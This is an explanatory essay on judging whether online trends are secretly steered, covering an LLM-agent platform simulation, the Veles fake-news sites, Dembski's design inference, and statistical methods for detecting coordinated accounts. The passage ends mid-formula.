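People also blame ranking algorithms when a few accounts dominate a platform or its users split into hostile camps. The ideal test of whether this happens without them would be to switch the algorithm off and let the platform develop from scratch, which no company is likely to allow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead built a small platform with 500 simulated users. Each user was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing a person with an age, income, religion and party taken from an American election survey. During 10,000 steps, randomly chosen users could post about a news story, repost another user's post or follow someone.

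In five runs of the basic version, the top 10 percent of users collected about 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and 10 percent of posts received 90 percent of reposts. About 92 percent of follows were between users on the same political side. This corresponds to an average score of −0.84 on a scale from −1, where nobody follows anyone from another side, to +1, where everybody follows only people from other sides.

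Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic version had a simple one. Half of each user's feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other half came from strangers' posts, favoring those with many reposts. Their chronological version is a fairer test because it filled that second half with the newest posts instead. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203, but the political division did not shrink.

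In this simulation, considerable inequality and strong political division appeared even without ranking by popularity, but the ranking caused much of the most extreme inequality. Removing it also increased the most partisan users' advantage in followers and reposts.

How much this tells us about people is uncertain. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate how much such a person avoids the other side, and that alone would produce political camps. All 500 simulated users ran on the same model, so any bias in it affected them all. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with two other language models, but different models can share a bias. They acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real data and that each run took several hours, which limited how many variations they could try. They present the findings as a starting point for research.

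### The false-news sites of Veles

In 2016, people in Veles, a Macedonian town of about 45,000, were running more than 100 websites that supported Donald Trump for US president (Silverman and Alexander, 2016, *How Teens In The Balkans Are Duping Trump Supporters With Fake News*). Many of the stories were false, including one that the pope had endorsed Trump. From America, this looked like a campaign. In April, the Washington Examiner wrote that the sites were "presumably designed to sway undecided voters" (Global Voices, 2016). After Hillary Clinton lost the election, she suggested that the sites' owners may have been working with Russia, CNN reported.

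Reporters and researchers who went to Veles mostly found people who wanted money from advertising. Hughes and Waismel-Manor (2021), in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, report that the average wage there was $380 a month, while the three site operators they interviewed each earned around €1,000 a month extra from their sites. Mirko Ceselkoski, a self-taught marketing specialist, told them that some of his students had begun with pages about health and celebrities, then found that politics paid better. The students tried advertisements against both candidates, and the ones against Clinton spread further and earned more.

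The sites resembled each other for two further reasons. Ceselkoski had reportedly taught more than 100 people in Veles how to make money online. Hughes and Waismel-Manor looked at the Facebook profiles of 13 operators and found that Ceselkoski was the only friend all 13 shared. Students in his course were also taught to list ten competing pages, check them every day and imitate whatever worked. So the operators had the same incentive, learned the same methods and copied each other's successes, which is enough to produce many similar websites in one town without anyone planning it.

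These operators tested headlines and dropped whatever failed, but they were optimizing for advertising revenue. If stories against Trump had earned more, they would presumably have published those, whereas a political campaign would not have switched sides. Later activity also suggests a financial motive. Meta.mk's *From Veles with clicks* reports that the big operations of 2016 may be gone, but smaller ones still seek clicks with stories about veterans or collectible cards supposedly about to be worth millions.

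OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), a later investigation by a network of investigative journalists and its partners, used registration records to trace the town's first US politics site to September 2015. The site belonged to Trajche Arsov, a libertarian lawyer with a keen interest in American politics, and his brother, rather than to apolitical teenagers. Arsov later worked for at least six months with the two Americans behind a partisan conservative website. One of them wrote more than 40 articles for Arsov's site, and that writer's brother wrote at least 670. Arsov nevertheless gave a commercial reason for choosing politics. He said he had found about ten conservative Facebook groups for every liberal one.

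OCCRP found that a small group with political interests cooperated across borders and that its members initially played this down. But its findings don't show that the group directed the rest of the town. The brothers' friends and other young men started their own sites after hearing how much money the first one made. Ceselkoski had also been teaching online marketing since 2011, four years before Arsov's site existed.

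The suspicion about Russia remains unproven. OCCRP found that an employee of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran covert political accounts, was in Macedonia three months before Arsov registered the site. Reporters found nothing connecting her to the site, and Arsov denied any link. Hughes and Waismel-Manor could not rule out that Russian operatives planted stories for people in Veles to find. An operator there who copied whatever was popular would have spread a planted story as readily as any other, without knowing its source.

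## Why an improbable pattern does not by itself show steering

From America, Veles looked like a campaign because more than 100 pro-Trump websites in one small town seemed too great a coincidence. Many suspicions of hidden steering start the same way, when someone notices a pattern that chance would hardly ever produce and concludes that somebody must have made it. Philosophers have examined this kind of argument closely in the dispute over whether we can detect the work of an intelligent designer in nature.

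### The explanatory filter

William Dembski, a mathematician, is a prominent member of the intelligent design movement, which holds that a designer made some features of living things. Dembski's book *The Design Inference* (1998) offers a general procedure for detecting design and takes no position on evolution. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, summarize this "explanatory filter" in five steps:

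1. Every event is due to regularity, chance or design, and to only one of them.
2. Regularity is the simplest explanation and design the least simple, so we should consider them in that order.
3. If the event was highly probable, we accept regularity.
4. Otherwise we accept chance, unless the event is both very improbable and "specified."
5. If we have rejected regularity and chance, we accept design.

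The word "specified" matters because improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 41 coin flips has a probability of about 1 in 2 trillion. To be evidence against chance, an improbable event must also fit a pattern that we can identify independently of it. Dembski's *Another Way to Detect Design?* compares this to archery, where hitting a small target is impressive only if nobody painted the target around the arrow after it landed.

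Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey whose job included drawing lots to decide which party came first on the ballot. First place gives a party an advantage, and Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. A fair draw would favor them that heavily about once in 50 billion tries. Dembski rules out regularity because we have background reasons to doubt that Caputo innocently used a biased method. He rules out chance because the result is very improbable and fits a simple pattern, the clerk's own party coming first. He therefore concludes by elimination that the result came from design, meaning that Caputo cheated.

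### What would a designer do?

Fitelson and colleagues agree that the ballots are evidence of cheating, but for a different reason. A clerk who wanted to help the Democrats would put them first nearly every time, and a fair draw would hardly ever do so. The filter uses only the probability of the ballots if Caputo was honest and leaves out their probability if he cheated.

They illustrate the problem with a lottery. Jones holds one of 10,000 tickets and wins. If this were the only lottery ever held, the filter could lead us to reject the idea that it was fair, just because Jones won. If there had been many lotteries, the filter would lead us to accept chance, even if we had good reason to think that Jones's cousin had rigged this one. But our suspicion should depend on what we know about the cousin, and very little on how many other lotteries were held.

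The filter also requires us to reject every possible explanation by regularity or chance, including those nobody has thought of. An analyst who shows that #FreezeFares could not have tripled through random posting has not ruled out imitation, a fare increase or a change to the ranking algorithm. *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (The Panda's Thumb, 2026) similarly objects that a low probability under an arbitrary model is no evidence of what natural selection could or could not produce.

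A design hypothesis must also make predictions of its own. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, says that "a designer made the eye" predicts only that eyes exist, until we add what the designer wanted and was able to do. Some critics of creationism overlook this when they argue that no good designer would have given the panda such a clumsy thumb, since they don't know that the designer wanted pandas to have a better one. Sober requires independent evidence for such assumptions, because anyone who can invent a designer's goals to suit the data can make a design hypothesis fit any data. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, similarly argues that for every designer who would probably have produced what we see, we can imagine another who probably would not.

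We do have such evidence about Caputo. He was a Democrat, first place was valuable, and he ran the draw. Suppose a cheating clerk would put Democrats first 95 percent of the time. The probability of the exact sequence of ballots is then 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.006. Under a fair draw it is 0.5⁴¹, so the likelihood ratio favors cheating by about 14 billion to 1.

### Dembski's counter-reply

Dembski answers that we can reject a hypothesis without having a better one, just as we can reject the idea that the moon is made of cheese without a rival theory. Suppose one urn is 50 percent white balls and another is 70 percent. Someone draws a ball 1,000 times from one of them, replacing it each time, and always gets white. The likelihood ratio favors the 70 percent urn by a factor of more than 10¹⁴⁵, but the sensible conclusion is that nobody drew at random from either urn.

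This is a good point, since a tiny p-value can be evidence that every hypothesis in a comparison is wrong, but it doesn't identify the correct explanation. Someone may have picked out white balls on purpose, or the black balls may have stuck to the bottom of the urn. The tiny p-value is a reason to look for more hypotheses, whereas under the filter, design is the only one left.

Dembski also argues that the comparison implicitly depends on specification. Every exact sequence of ballots is equally improbable under a fair draw, he says, so we have to choose "at least 40 Democrats" as the event that matters. The calculation above used the exact sequence, so it did not need this step. Counting all 41 sequences with exactly one Republican would multiply both probabilities by 41 and leave the ratio unchanged. We look at party because of what we think Caputo wanted.

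Another objection is that designers are too inventive for us to predict what they will do, yet we still recognize their work. Dembski quotes Sober's admission that archaeologists can identify tools without knowing what they were for. But archaeologists know a lot about toolmakers in general, including that they had hands, worked stone and needed to cut things. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* argues that Sober's demand for independent evidence is too strict and would rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. Even if that is right, we still need some idea of what a designer would do to make a comparison.

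Finally, Dembski objects that the probabilities assigned to design are subjective and could lead to injustice. Fitelson and colleagues wrote that the judges found against Caputo, but Dembski points out that the New Jersey Supreme Court did not conclude that Caputo had cheated and only suggested safeguards for future draws. My 95 percent figure above is also subjective, but lowering it to 80 percent still gives a ratio of about 58 million. The bigger problem is that the ratio of 14 billion compares cheating only with a fair draw. An honest clerk with a faulty method, such as poorly mixed lots, could have produced the same record.

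Dembski has wavered on whether the three explanations exclude each other. In 2008 he wrote that they do not, and that he had "pretty much dispensed with" the filter. He withdrew this in 2020 in *Retirement ≠ Repudiation*, saying that the filter works if we are clear about what we are explaining. On an old car, chance may explain the pattern of rust on the doors while design explains the chassis. This helps with hashtags, since the timing of a surge and its size may have different causes, but not when a ranking change and a consultancy have both multiplied the same total.

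### From "someone" to a particular actor

The claim "Someone is behind #FreezeFares" has the same weakness as the claim that an unspecified designer is responsible. That someone might want to lower fares or to discredit the protest, and might control ten accounts or 10,000. Each possibility would lead to different activity, so the analyst cannot say how probable the surge would be if the claim were true.

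The claim becomes testable when it describes an actor, a goal and an ability. For example, "a consultancy with about 2,000 accounts is working for a client who wants to stop the fare increase" predicts that the 4,000 extra posts come mostly from a limited group of accounts. If they came from 4,000 long-established accounts that each posted once, that would count against the claim. The analyst doesn't need to name the actor yet, but does need evidence of its goal and ability that is independent of the surge, such as a leaked contract or records of the consultancy's previous campaigns.

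Asking who benefits is a poor way to detect steering, because almost every trend benefits somebody. A protest about train fares could benefit the opposition party, bus companies, bicycle shops and any foreign government that wants the country divided. If an analyst would find a beneficiary for every steered trend and for 95 percent of unsteered ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. The false-news sites in Veles benefited Trump, but most of the operators whom reporters and researchers interviewed wanted advertising money. A list of beneficiaries can suggest whom to investigate, but it doesn't show that any of them steered the trend.

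### Why most alarms can be false

Even a specific hypothesis and a good test can mislead if steering is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 trends is steered, and that a test flags 90 percent of steered trends and 2 percent of the others. Among 100,000 trends, we would expect these results:

| | Steered | Not steered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
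| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged trends are steered, or about 4 percent. A flag multiplies the odds of steering by 45, but the starting odds were 1 to 999. If a former employee's tip had already raised the odds for one hashtag to 1 to 20, the same flag would raise the probability to 69 percent. In practice, nobody knows the true share of steered trends, because investigators can count only the campaigns they have caught.

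Running many tests also produces improbable results by chance. Suppose a platform tests 10,000 hashtags, none of them steered, and flags any with a p-value below 0.001. It should expect about 10 false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99.9 percent. A report that described only the flagged hashtags, without mentioning how many were tested, would look convincing.

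The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 1 in 1,000, the platform would flag a hashtag only if its p-value was below 1 in 10 million. This stricter threshold would also make it miss more of the faint campaigns.

In *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, Dembski argues that a threshold such as 0.05 is arbitrary unless it reflects how many opportunities there were for the event to happen or for someone to find a pattern in it. Fitelson and colleagues reply that it is unclear which opportunities to count. For #FreezeFares, the count might include every hashtag about trains, or every hashtag in the country over the past year. An analyst can at least report how many hashtags they examined.

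The number of patterns examined matters as much as the number of hashtags. Suppose an analyst looks at 200 features of an ordinary surge, such as posting times, account ages and favorite emojis. At a threshold of 0.01, about two will look strange by chance, and if the features are independent, there is an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. The analyst notices that many posts appeared at exactly 8:07, calculates how rarely that happens, and reports a p-value of 0.01. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the analyst would have reported some other oddity if the posting times had been normal.

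Dembski is right that a pattern discovered afterwards can still be good evidence. A codebreaker finds the key only after intercepting a message, and nobody thinks the message was random. But a key worked out from the first few lines can be tested on the rest, where a wrong one would fail. Our analyst could likewise look for a pattern in Monday's posts and test it on Tuesday's. If the peak at 8:07 returned on Tuesday, it would probably not be chance, though the cause might just be a crowded train reaching the city at that time.

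### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

Hamilton 68, a well-known attempt to track Russian influence, shows how these problems combine. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group backed by the German Marshall Fund, launched the website in August 2017. It displayed the hashtags, topics and links most popular among 600 Twitter accounts that the group had tied to Russian influence efforts. Its makers later described it, in *A View from the Digital Trenches*, as an attempt at "an early warning mechanism" for information operations. Journalists repeatedly used it to report that Russian bots were promoting American hashtags.

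Meduza (2017) noted at the launch that the makers kept the list secret. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains that the accounts would change their behavior if named, and that the makers did not want to accuse even one person wrongly. They believed the list was at least 98 percent accurate, which would leave up to 12 irrelevant accounts. An account could be relevant without being run by Russia, because the list deliberately combined accounts probably controlled by the Russian government with those of independent supporters of Russia and of people who had been influenced by either group, perhaps without knowing it.

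Twitter identified the accounts on the list from the website's requests for data. In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published the company's internal emails about it. According to Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), Twitter found 644 accounts, only 36 of which were registered in Russia. Staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots." Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the dashboard would lead people to mistake conservative conversations for Russian ones. The article also quotes his objection to the idea that anyone who discusses certain themes must have fallen for Russian propaganda.

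In reply, Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* says that the makers never called all the accounts Russian bots, and had said publicly that some were real users and many were outside Russia. It says that they repeatedly corrected journalists, and that the accounts' most common subjects on almost every day were Ukraine, Russia and Syria. It also says that the team did not individually review every account, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the team had manually reviewed the final list.

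The emails Taibbi published show that Twitter's staff thought the dashboard's list was badly chosen. They do not show that its makers meant to deceive, so they do not establish his claim that the dashboard is a scam. The makers disclosed in their published method that the list included people Russia did not control. The count of 36 also does not settle who ran the other accounts, since a covert operator can register an account elsewhere.

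The more basic problem was the lack of a comparison. If many of the listed accounts belonged to American conservatives, a conservative hashtag would often be popular among them whether or not Russia was promoting it. An analyst would have needed to know how often similar conservatives not on the list used the same hashtag. J.M. Berger, who developed methods for the project, acknowledged at the launch that some people agree with Russia's positions but "came to those views through a different route." The dashboard also ranked hashtags by popularity and growth, so journalists always had a top hashtag to report.

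In the dispute over #ReleaseTheMemo, a 2018 campaign to publish a Republican memo about government surveillance, the makers point out that Twitter later identified accounts tied to foreign information operations that had mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. This is evidence that foreign operators took part. But it doesn't show that the hashtag needed them to spread, because the makers' own analysis at the time was that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the activity.

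## Finding accounts that act together

Hamilton 68 started with a list of suspect accounts and tracked what they posted. Most researchers who look for hidden campaigns instead collect all the posts about a subject and search them for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be unconnected.

### From a company rule to a research definition

Facebook, now called Meta, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, while acting against accounts run by the Internet Research Agency. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term's meaning changed. The first definition covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019, the company narrowed this to operations in which fake accounts are central.

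The narrower rule left out some effective campaigns. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which inflated the expected attendance and left an embarrassing number of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the teenagers, because they did not use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook users. Companies also judge the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter reported removing parts of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, while Reddit considered the material low-quality and one-sided but within its rules.

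Companies write these definitions to decide which accounts to remove. Most researchers have borrowed Meta's, and others define coordination as whatever their own method detects, such as posting the same thing within minutes. After reviewing 122 papers, Mannocci and colleagues propose a general definition: a group of users who perform "synergic actions" in pursuit of an intent. Actions are synergic if they reinforce each other, so that the group can achieve more than its members could separately. Such groups can then differ in four ways:

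| Dimension | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Whether members are open about who they are | Activists using their own names; trolls with invented identities |
| Harmfulness | The damage they do | Sharing information after a disaster; harassing someone |
| Orchestration | How much planning there is, and who controls it | Small investors organizing on Reddit to buy GameStop shares; bots obeying one operator |
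| Change over time | Whether the group alters its behavior | Spam bots repeating one action; a state campaign that changes tactics over years |

Knowing one dimension doesn't settle the others. Many protesters in the Arab Spring hid their names to avoid reprisals, which made them inauthentic but mostly harmless, while some hate groups are open about who they are. Change over time helps identify an optimizer, because a group that switches tactics after a setback shows the adaptation that steering requires.

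The orchestration scale is less satisfactory. At its lowest end, Mannocci and colleagues include viral trends in which users copy what they see. Those users may share no aim, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of intent. It is clearer to call them imitators and keep "coordination" for accounts that act together toward a shared aim.

Intent is usually invisible, so detection has to rely on actions. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* that false positives can silence activists.

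### From shared posts to clusters

The standard method starts with a record of which accounts shared which items, such as posts, links or hashtags. Sharing an obscure item says more about two accounts than sharing a famous one, so the analyst gives rare items more weight. The usual formula, called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), has several versions. Silva and colleagues use this one:

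weight = times the account used the item × ln(1 + N ÷ n)

N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. Suppose there are 10,000 accounts. If 5,000 of them shared a comedian's video, each share of it has a weight of 1.1. If only ten shared a blog post, each share of it has a weight of 6.9.

Each account now has a list of weights, with one entry for every item. The analyst compares two lists using cosine similarity, which is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if their lists are identical or proportional:

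similarity of a and b = Σ aⱼbⱼ ÷ (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ bⱼ²)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the weights of item j for the two accounts. Suppose Ann shared the comedian's video and the blog post. Ben shared the same blog post and a football clip as popular as the comedian's video. Cal shared the comedian's video and a different blog post, also with ten shares. Ben and Cal each have one item in common with Ann, so without the weights both would have a similarity of 0.5 to her. With the weights, Ben's similarity is 0.98 and Cal's is 0.02.

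The analyst then draws a network with stronger links between more similar accounts. Two accounts can be linked even if neither has followed or replied to the other, which helps when their operators are hiding a connection. Next, the analyst removes the weak links. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of links in a network of accounts that retweeted messages about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization. The remaining links revealed two groups, one retweeting messages that supported the organization and the other retweeting messages that opposed it.

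Finally, software divides the network into clusters. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) used the Louvain algorithm to do this for Twitter users discussing the 2019 British election. The algorithm looks for groups with more links among their members than chance would predict.

This method can flag accounts that aren't coordinating, because every network has a strongest 0.5 percent of links. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä warn in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) that current methods produce clusters even when accounts act independently. So an analyst needs to know how similar two accounts would be by chance.

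### How much similarity would chance produce?

Silva and colleagues answer this with a null model. The data can be pictured as a list with two columns, an account on the left and an item it used on the right, with one row for every use. Shuffling the right-hand column randomizes which account has which item, but each account keeps the same number of rows and each item appears as often as before.

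If we shuffled the list many times, we could see how similar any two accounts tend to be by chance. Because full shuffling would take too much computing, the researchers approximated it. For each combination of activity levels, they drew items at random from the list 100,000 times and calculated the similarity each time. The p-value for a real pair is then:

p = (1 + random similarities at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

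If 499 of the random similarities were at least as high, p would be 0.005. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps p from being zero, which no finite number of draws could justify.

Very active accounts can use similar hashtags just by chance. In data from a Cuban influence operation, researchers picked two pairs of accounts that both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, p was below 0.01, meaning that fewer than 1 percent of random pairs with the same activity were at least as similar. For the more active pair, p was above 0.9. Two people who each draw ten cards from a huge mixed pile will probably have quite different hands, but if they each draw 500, their hands will contain much the same mix. In the Cuban data, the typical similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 for accounts with 500.

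Silva and colleagues conclude that the first pair is likely coordinated and the second is not. The second conclusion goes too far, because one person could still be running both accounts. A high p-value means only that the hashtags are no evidence of coordination.

The first conclusion also needs care because there are so many pairs. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1 percent had a p-value below 0.01. Even if the null model were correct for every pair, we would expect up to about 8,000 such results, so a single one is weak evidence. A stronger case has to combine several kinds of evidence.

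The researchers therefore calculated separate p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and tried two ways of combining them: taking the smallest or multiplying all three. For example, p-values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.04 have a minimum of 0.04 and a product of 0.0002. They used each method with four ways of scoring an account, which made eight variants. The score was based on the account's most suspicious partner, the product across all its partners, its number of suspicious partners, or a measure that also considers how well connected those partners are.

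Multiplying p-values counts some evidence twice, because people who retweet the same posts tend to use the same hashtags. Multiplying across partners also makes an account look more suspicious just for having many partners. For example, a hundred unremarkable p-values of 0.5 have a product of less than 1 in 10³⁰. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their combined scores are not true p-values, and use them only to rank accounts from most to least suspicious.

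Two other choices in the method would make the consultancy's use of #FreezeFares harder to detect. The hashtag analysis includes only accounts that used at least ten different hashtags, each used by at least ten accounts. If the consultancy's accounts used only #FreezeFares, the analysis would leave them out. The null model also takes each item's popularity from the data, which includes any posts by coordinated accounts. If the consultancy used the hashtag heavily, it would look popular, and sharing it would seem less surprising.

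### Results on nine known operations

Silva and colleagues tested the variants on nine operations that Twitter had linked to six states. Each dataset also included ordinary accounts that had discussed related topics on the same dates. The team measured success mainly by AUC, short for "area under the curve." AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen account from the operation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary account, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means that the method tends to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious.

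The best variant on average multiplied p-values at both stages and had a mean AUC of about 0.75. The results for individual operations varied widely:

| Operation | Accounts tested (operation / ordinary) | AUC of the best variant on average | Range across all eight variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 / 104 | 1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 / 1,505 | 0.97 | 0.84–0.98 |
| Ecuador | 227 / 358 | 0.93 | 0.64–0.93 |
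| UAE | 2,822 / 450 | 0.88 | 0.55–0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 / 113 | 0.76 | 0.52–0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 / 1,106 | 0.67 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Iran 4 | 227 / 283 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 / 416 | 0.60 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 / 700 | 0.34 | 0.22–0.56 |

The ranking was almost perfect for Venezuela 1, but six of the eight variants did worse than chance on Iran 6. The two that did better than 0.5 scored each account only by its most suspicious partner. The null model doesn't account for topics or communities, so ordinary people who care about the same subject can look coordinated because they share the same material, which may have happened with Iran 6.

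No variant was best in every case. The highest score on Iran 4, 0.79, came from the variant that factored in how well connected an account's partners are, but that variant scored only 0.22 on Iran 6. An analyst investigating a new operation would not know which variant to choose.

The test was also easier than real detection in one respect, because it included similar numbers of both kinds of account. After the researchers removed accounts with too little activity, about 4,900 accounts from operations and 5,000 ordinary accounts remained. On a whole platform, ordinary accounts vastly outnumber the others, so most alarms could be false even if the AUC were high.

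### Did states coordinate with each other?

Ordinary accounts also mattered in a dispute about whether governments run joint campaigns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied about 120 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed operations. They counted how often accounts from one state retweeted, replied to, mentioned or quoted accounts from another, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states."

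Some details do look like cooperation. Cuban and Venezuelan accounts interacted 6,469 times, and many belonged to teams with their own leaders, emojis and hashtags. In another case, 329 Iranian accounts interacted with 54 Russian ones, mostly by retweeting them. But one of the central Russian accounts claimed to represent Tennessee Republicans, and anyone interested in American politics might have retweeted it without knowing it was Russian.

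The main problem is that Wang and colleagues assumed that every interaction between state-backed accounts was coordinated. They counted about 36,000 interactions between states, or roughly 3 for every 10,000 tweets. Without knowing how often ordinary users with similar interests retweet each other, we can't tell whether that rate is high. Wang and colleagues themselves note that Iran may have been a passive participant in some cases, because accounts from other countries were retweeting its state-controlled news outlets.

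Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added the missing comparison. For each operation, they used ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics during the same period. They compared accounts by shared retweets, links, hashtags and wording, and by how often they retweeted the same sources within ten seconds. For direct retweets and replies, they gave each account a score:

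score = (S ÷ T) × (S ÷ P)

S is the number of times the account retweeted the other state's accounts, T is its total number of retweets, and P is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. Suppose those accounts wrote 1,000 posts and a user retweeted ten of them. If the user made 100 retweets in total, the score is 0.001. If the user made 10,000, the score is 0.00001. The score falls as total retweets rise because someone who retweets a lot will occasionally retweet almost anybody.

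The researchers then used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and checks whether those from the operations tend to be higher. In 197 tests, they found no statistically significant evidence of coordination between any two states. The operations scored higher than ordinary accounts in only nine comparisons, with p-values from 0.39 to 0.61. Retweets between Qatar's accounts and those of Egypt and the UAE, which had looked suspicious in the raw totals, had a p-value of 0.49. The nine comparisons did not include the Cuba-Venezuela or Russia-Iran pairs.

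This removes most of the support for the broad claim, but it doesn't show that the states acted alone. The test compares whole groups, so it could miss a few dozen accounts that worked together while hundreds of others did not. Pantè and colleagues also had no ordinary accounts to compare with those from six of the original thirteen states: Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Uganda. In the 2023 study, Saudi accounts had initiated the most interactions with other states.

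### Extending the method to video

Most of this research uses Twitter, where posts are short texts that people often repost. TikTok users repost less, and much of what they say is in sound and pictures. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) adapted the network method to 1.35 million videos about the US presidential election, which 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024. They looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, posted within minutes of each other, linked to the same websites, or shared nearly identical speech or images.

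A group of 68 accounts found in August used identical sequences of hashtags. All their usernames began with the name of the same presidential candidate, and all their videos had the same watermark. More than a third had computer-generated voices. In September, a separate group of 42 accounts posted identical speech at the same moment over different pictures. The voice resembled a candidate's, but a comparison of 426 clips with 3,268 genuine recordings suggested that much of the speech was synthetic.

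Speech helped identify accounts acting together only after the researchers tightened their test. In an earlier version of the study, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) linked users who said similar things and posted within a day of each other. This connected huge numbers of ordinary users who had reused the same news footage or rally clips. The 2026 version linked two accounts only if they had posted identical transcripts in the same second at least twice, which strangers would hardly ever do by chance.

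Other signals failed to identify coordinated accounts because ordinary users produce them all the time. TikTok's Duet and Stitch features let people add their own video to someone else's, and users mostly used them to give their opinion. Shared replies picked out very active partisans who argued with the other side, but their posts were neither synchronized nor repetitive.

Even a well-supported cluster may not have a political motive. One group posted identical videos advertising both Republican and Democratic merchandise, apparently for money, like the website owners in Veles. The researchers had no list of known operations to check their results against, so two people inspected the clusters by hand. The matching videos are strong evidence that the accounts worked together, but weaker evidence that they hid who they were, since many accounts displayed a candidate's name.

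Different signals mostly revealed different accounts, even within the campaign for one candidate, so an analyst who used only one signal would have missed much of the activity. Luceri and colleagues describe their findings as a lower limit on such activity. An operator could avoid the same-second test by delaying each post by a random few minutes.

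## How faint a coordinated campaign can be and still be found

An operator can make a campaign harder to find by delaying each post by a random few minutes, and harder still by also having the accounts post less often. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues work out how weak the pattern can get before no test can find it reliably. That limit depends on how many accounts the campaign has, how many other accounts surround it, and how closely its members synchronize their activity.

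### A raised block in a table of pairs

The researchers compare pairs of accounts that acted on the same item, for example by using the same hashtag. Each time one account uses the hashtag, they measure how long the other takes to use it next, and they average these delays. They then redraw the times of the posts at random 100 times under a null model of ordinary posting. They calculate a p-value for the item from how often the random average is at least as short as the real one, and combine the p-values for all the items the two accounts share.

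The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how close together two posts must be to count as coordinated. Researchers have never agreed on this. Panayiotou (2026) notes in *Setting the clock* that earlier studies used windows from seconds to weeks.

Next, each p-value becomes a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

A p-value of 0.9 gives a score of −0.9, 0.37 gives about 0, and 0.01 gives 3.6. If accounts act independently and the null model is right, the scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A pair of accounts with no items in common gets a score of 0.

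The scores form a table with a row and a column for each of n accounts. If k of the accounts coordinate and we list them first, their pairs form a block in the corner where the scores average μ instead of 0. The analyst doesn't know which accounts to list first, so the block's entries are scattered across the table. Among independent pairs, 5 percent have a p-value below 0.05. In the paper's model, about 10 percent of the campaign's pairs do if μ is 0.3, and about 22 percent if μ is 1.

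### Impossible, hard and easy

Below a certain value of μ, no test is reliable, however much computing power the analyst has:

μ_IT = the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) and √2 × n ÷ k²

The first expression applies to small groups. It contains n/k because a bigger crowd has more possible groups in it, and some of them will look coordinated by chance. Iannucci and colleagues prove that below μ_IT, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real campaign add up to at least 0.34 for any test, compared with 1 for flipping a coin. They call detection in this range impossible, which is a little strong because the bound doesn't rule out a test that does better than a coin flip.

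Above μ_IT, a campaign may be detectable in principle but still too hard to find in practice. The paper considers two fast tests. One adds up all the scores in the table and checks whether the total is too high. The other, the spectral test, uses the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that measures its strongest overall pattern. They begin to work at these values:

μ_sum = √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1))

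μ_spec = √n ÷ (k − 1)

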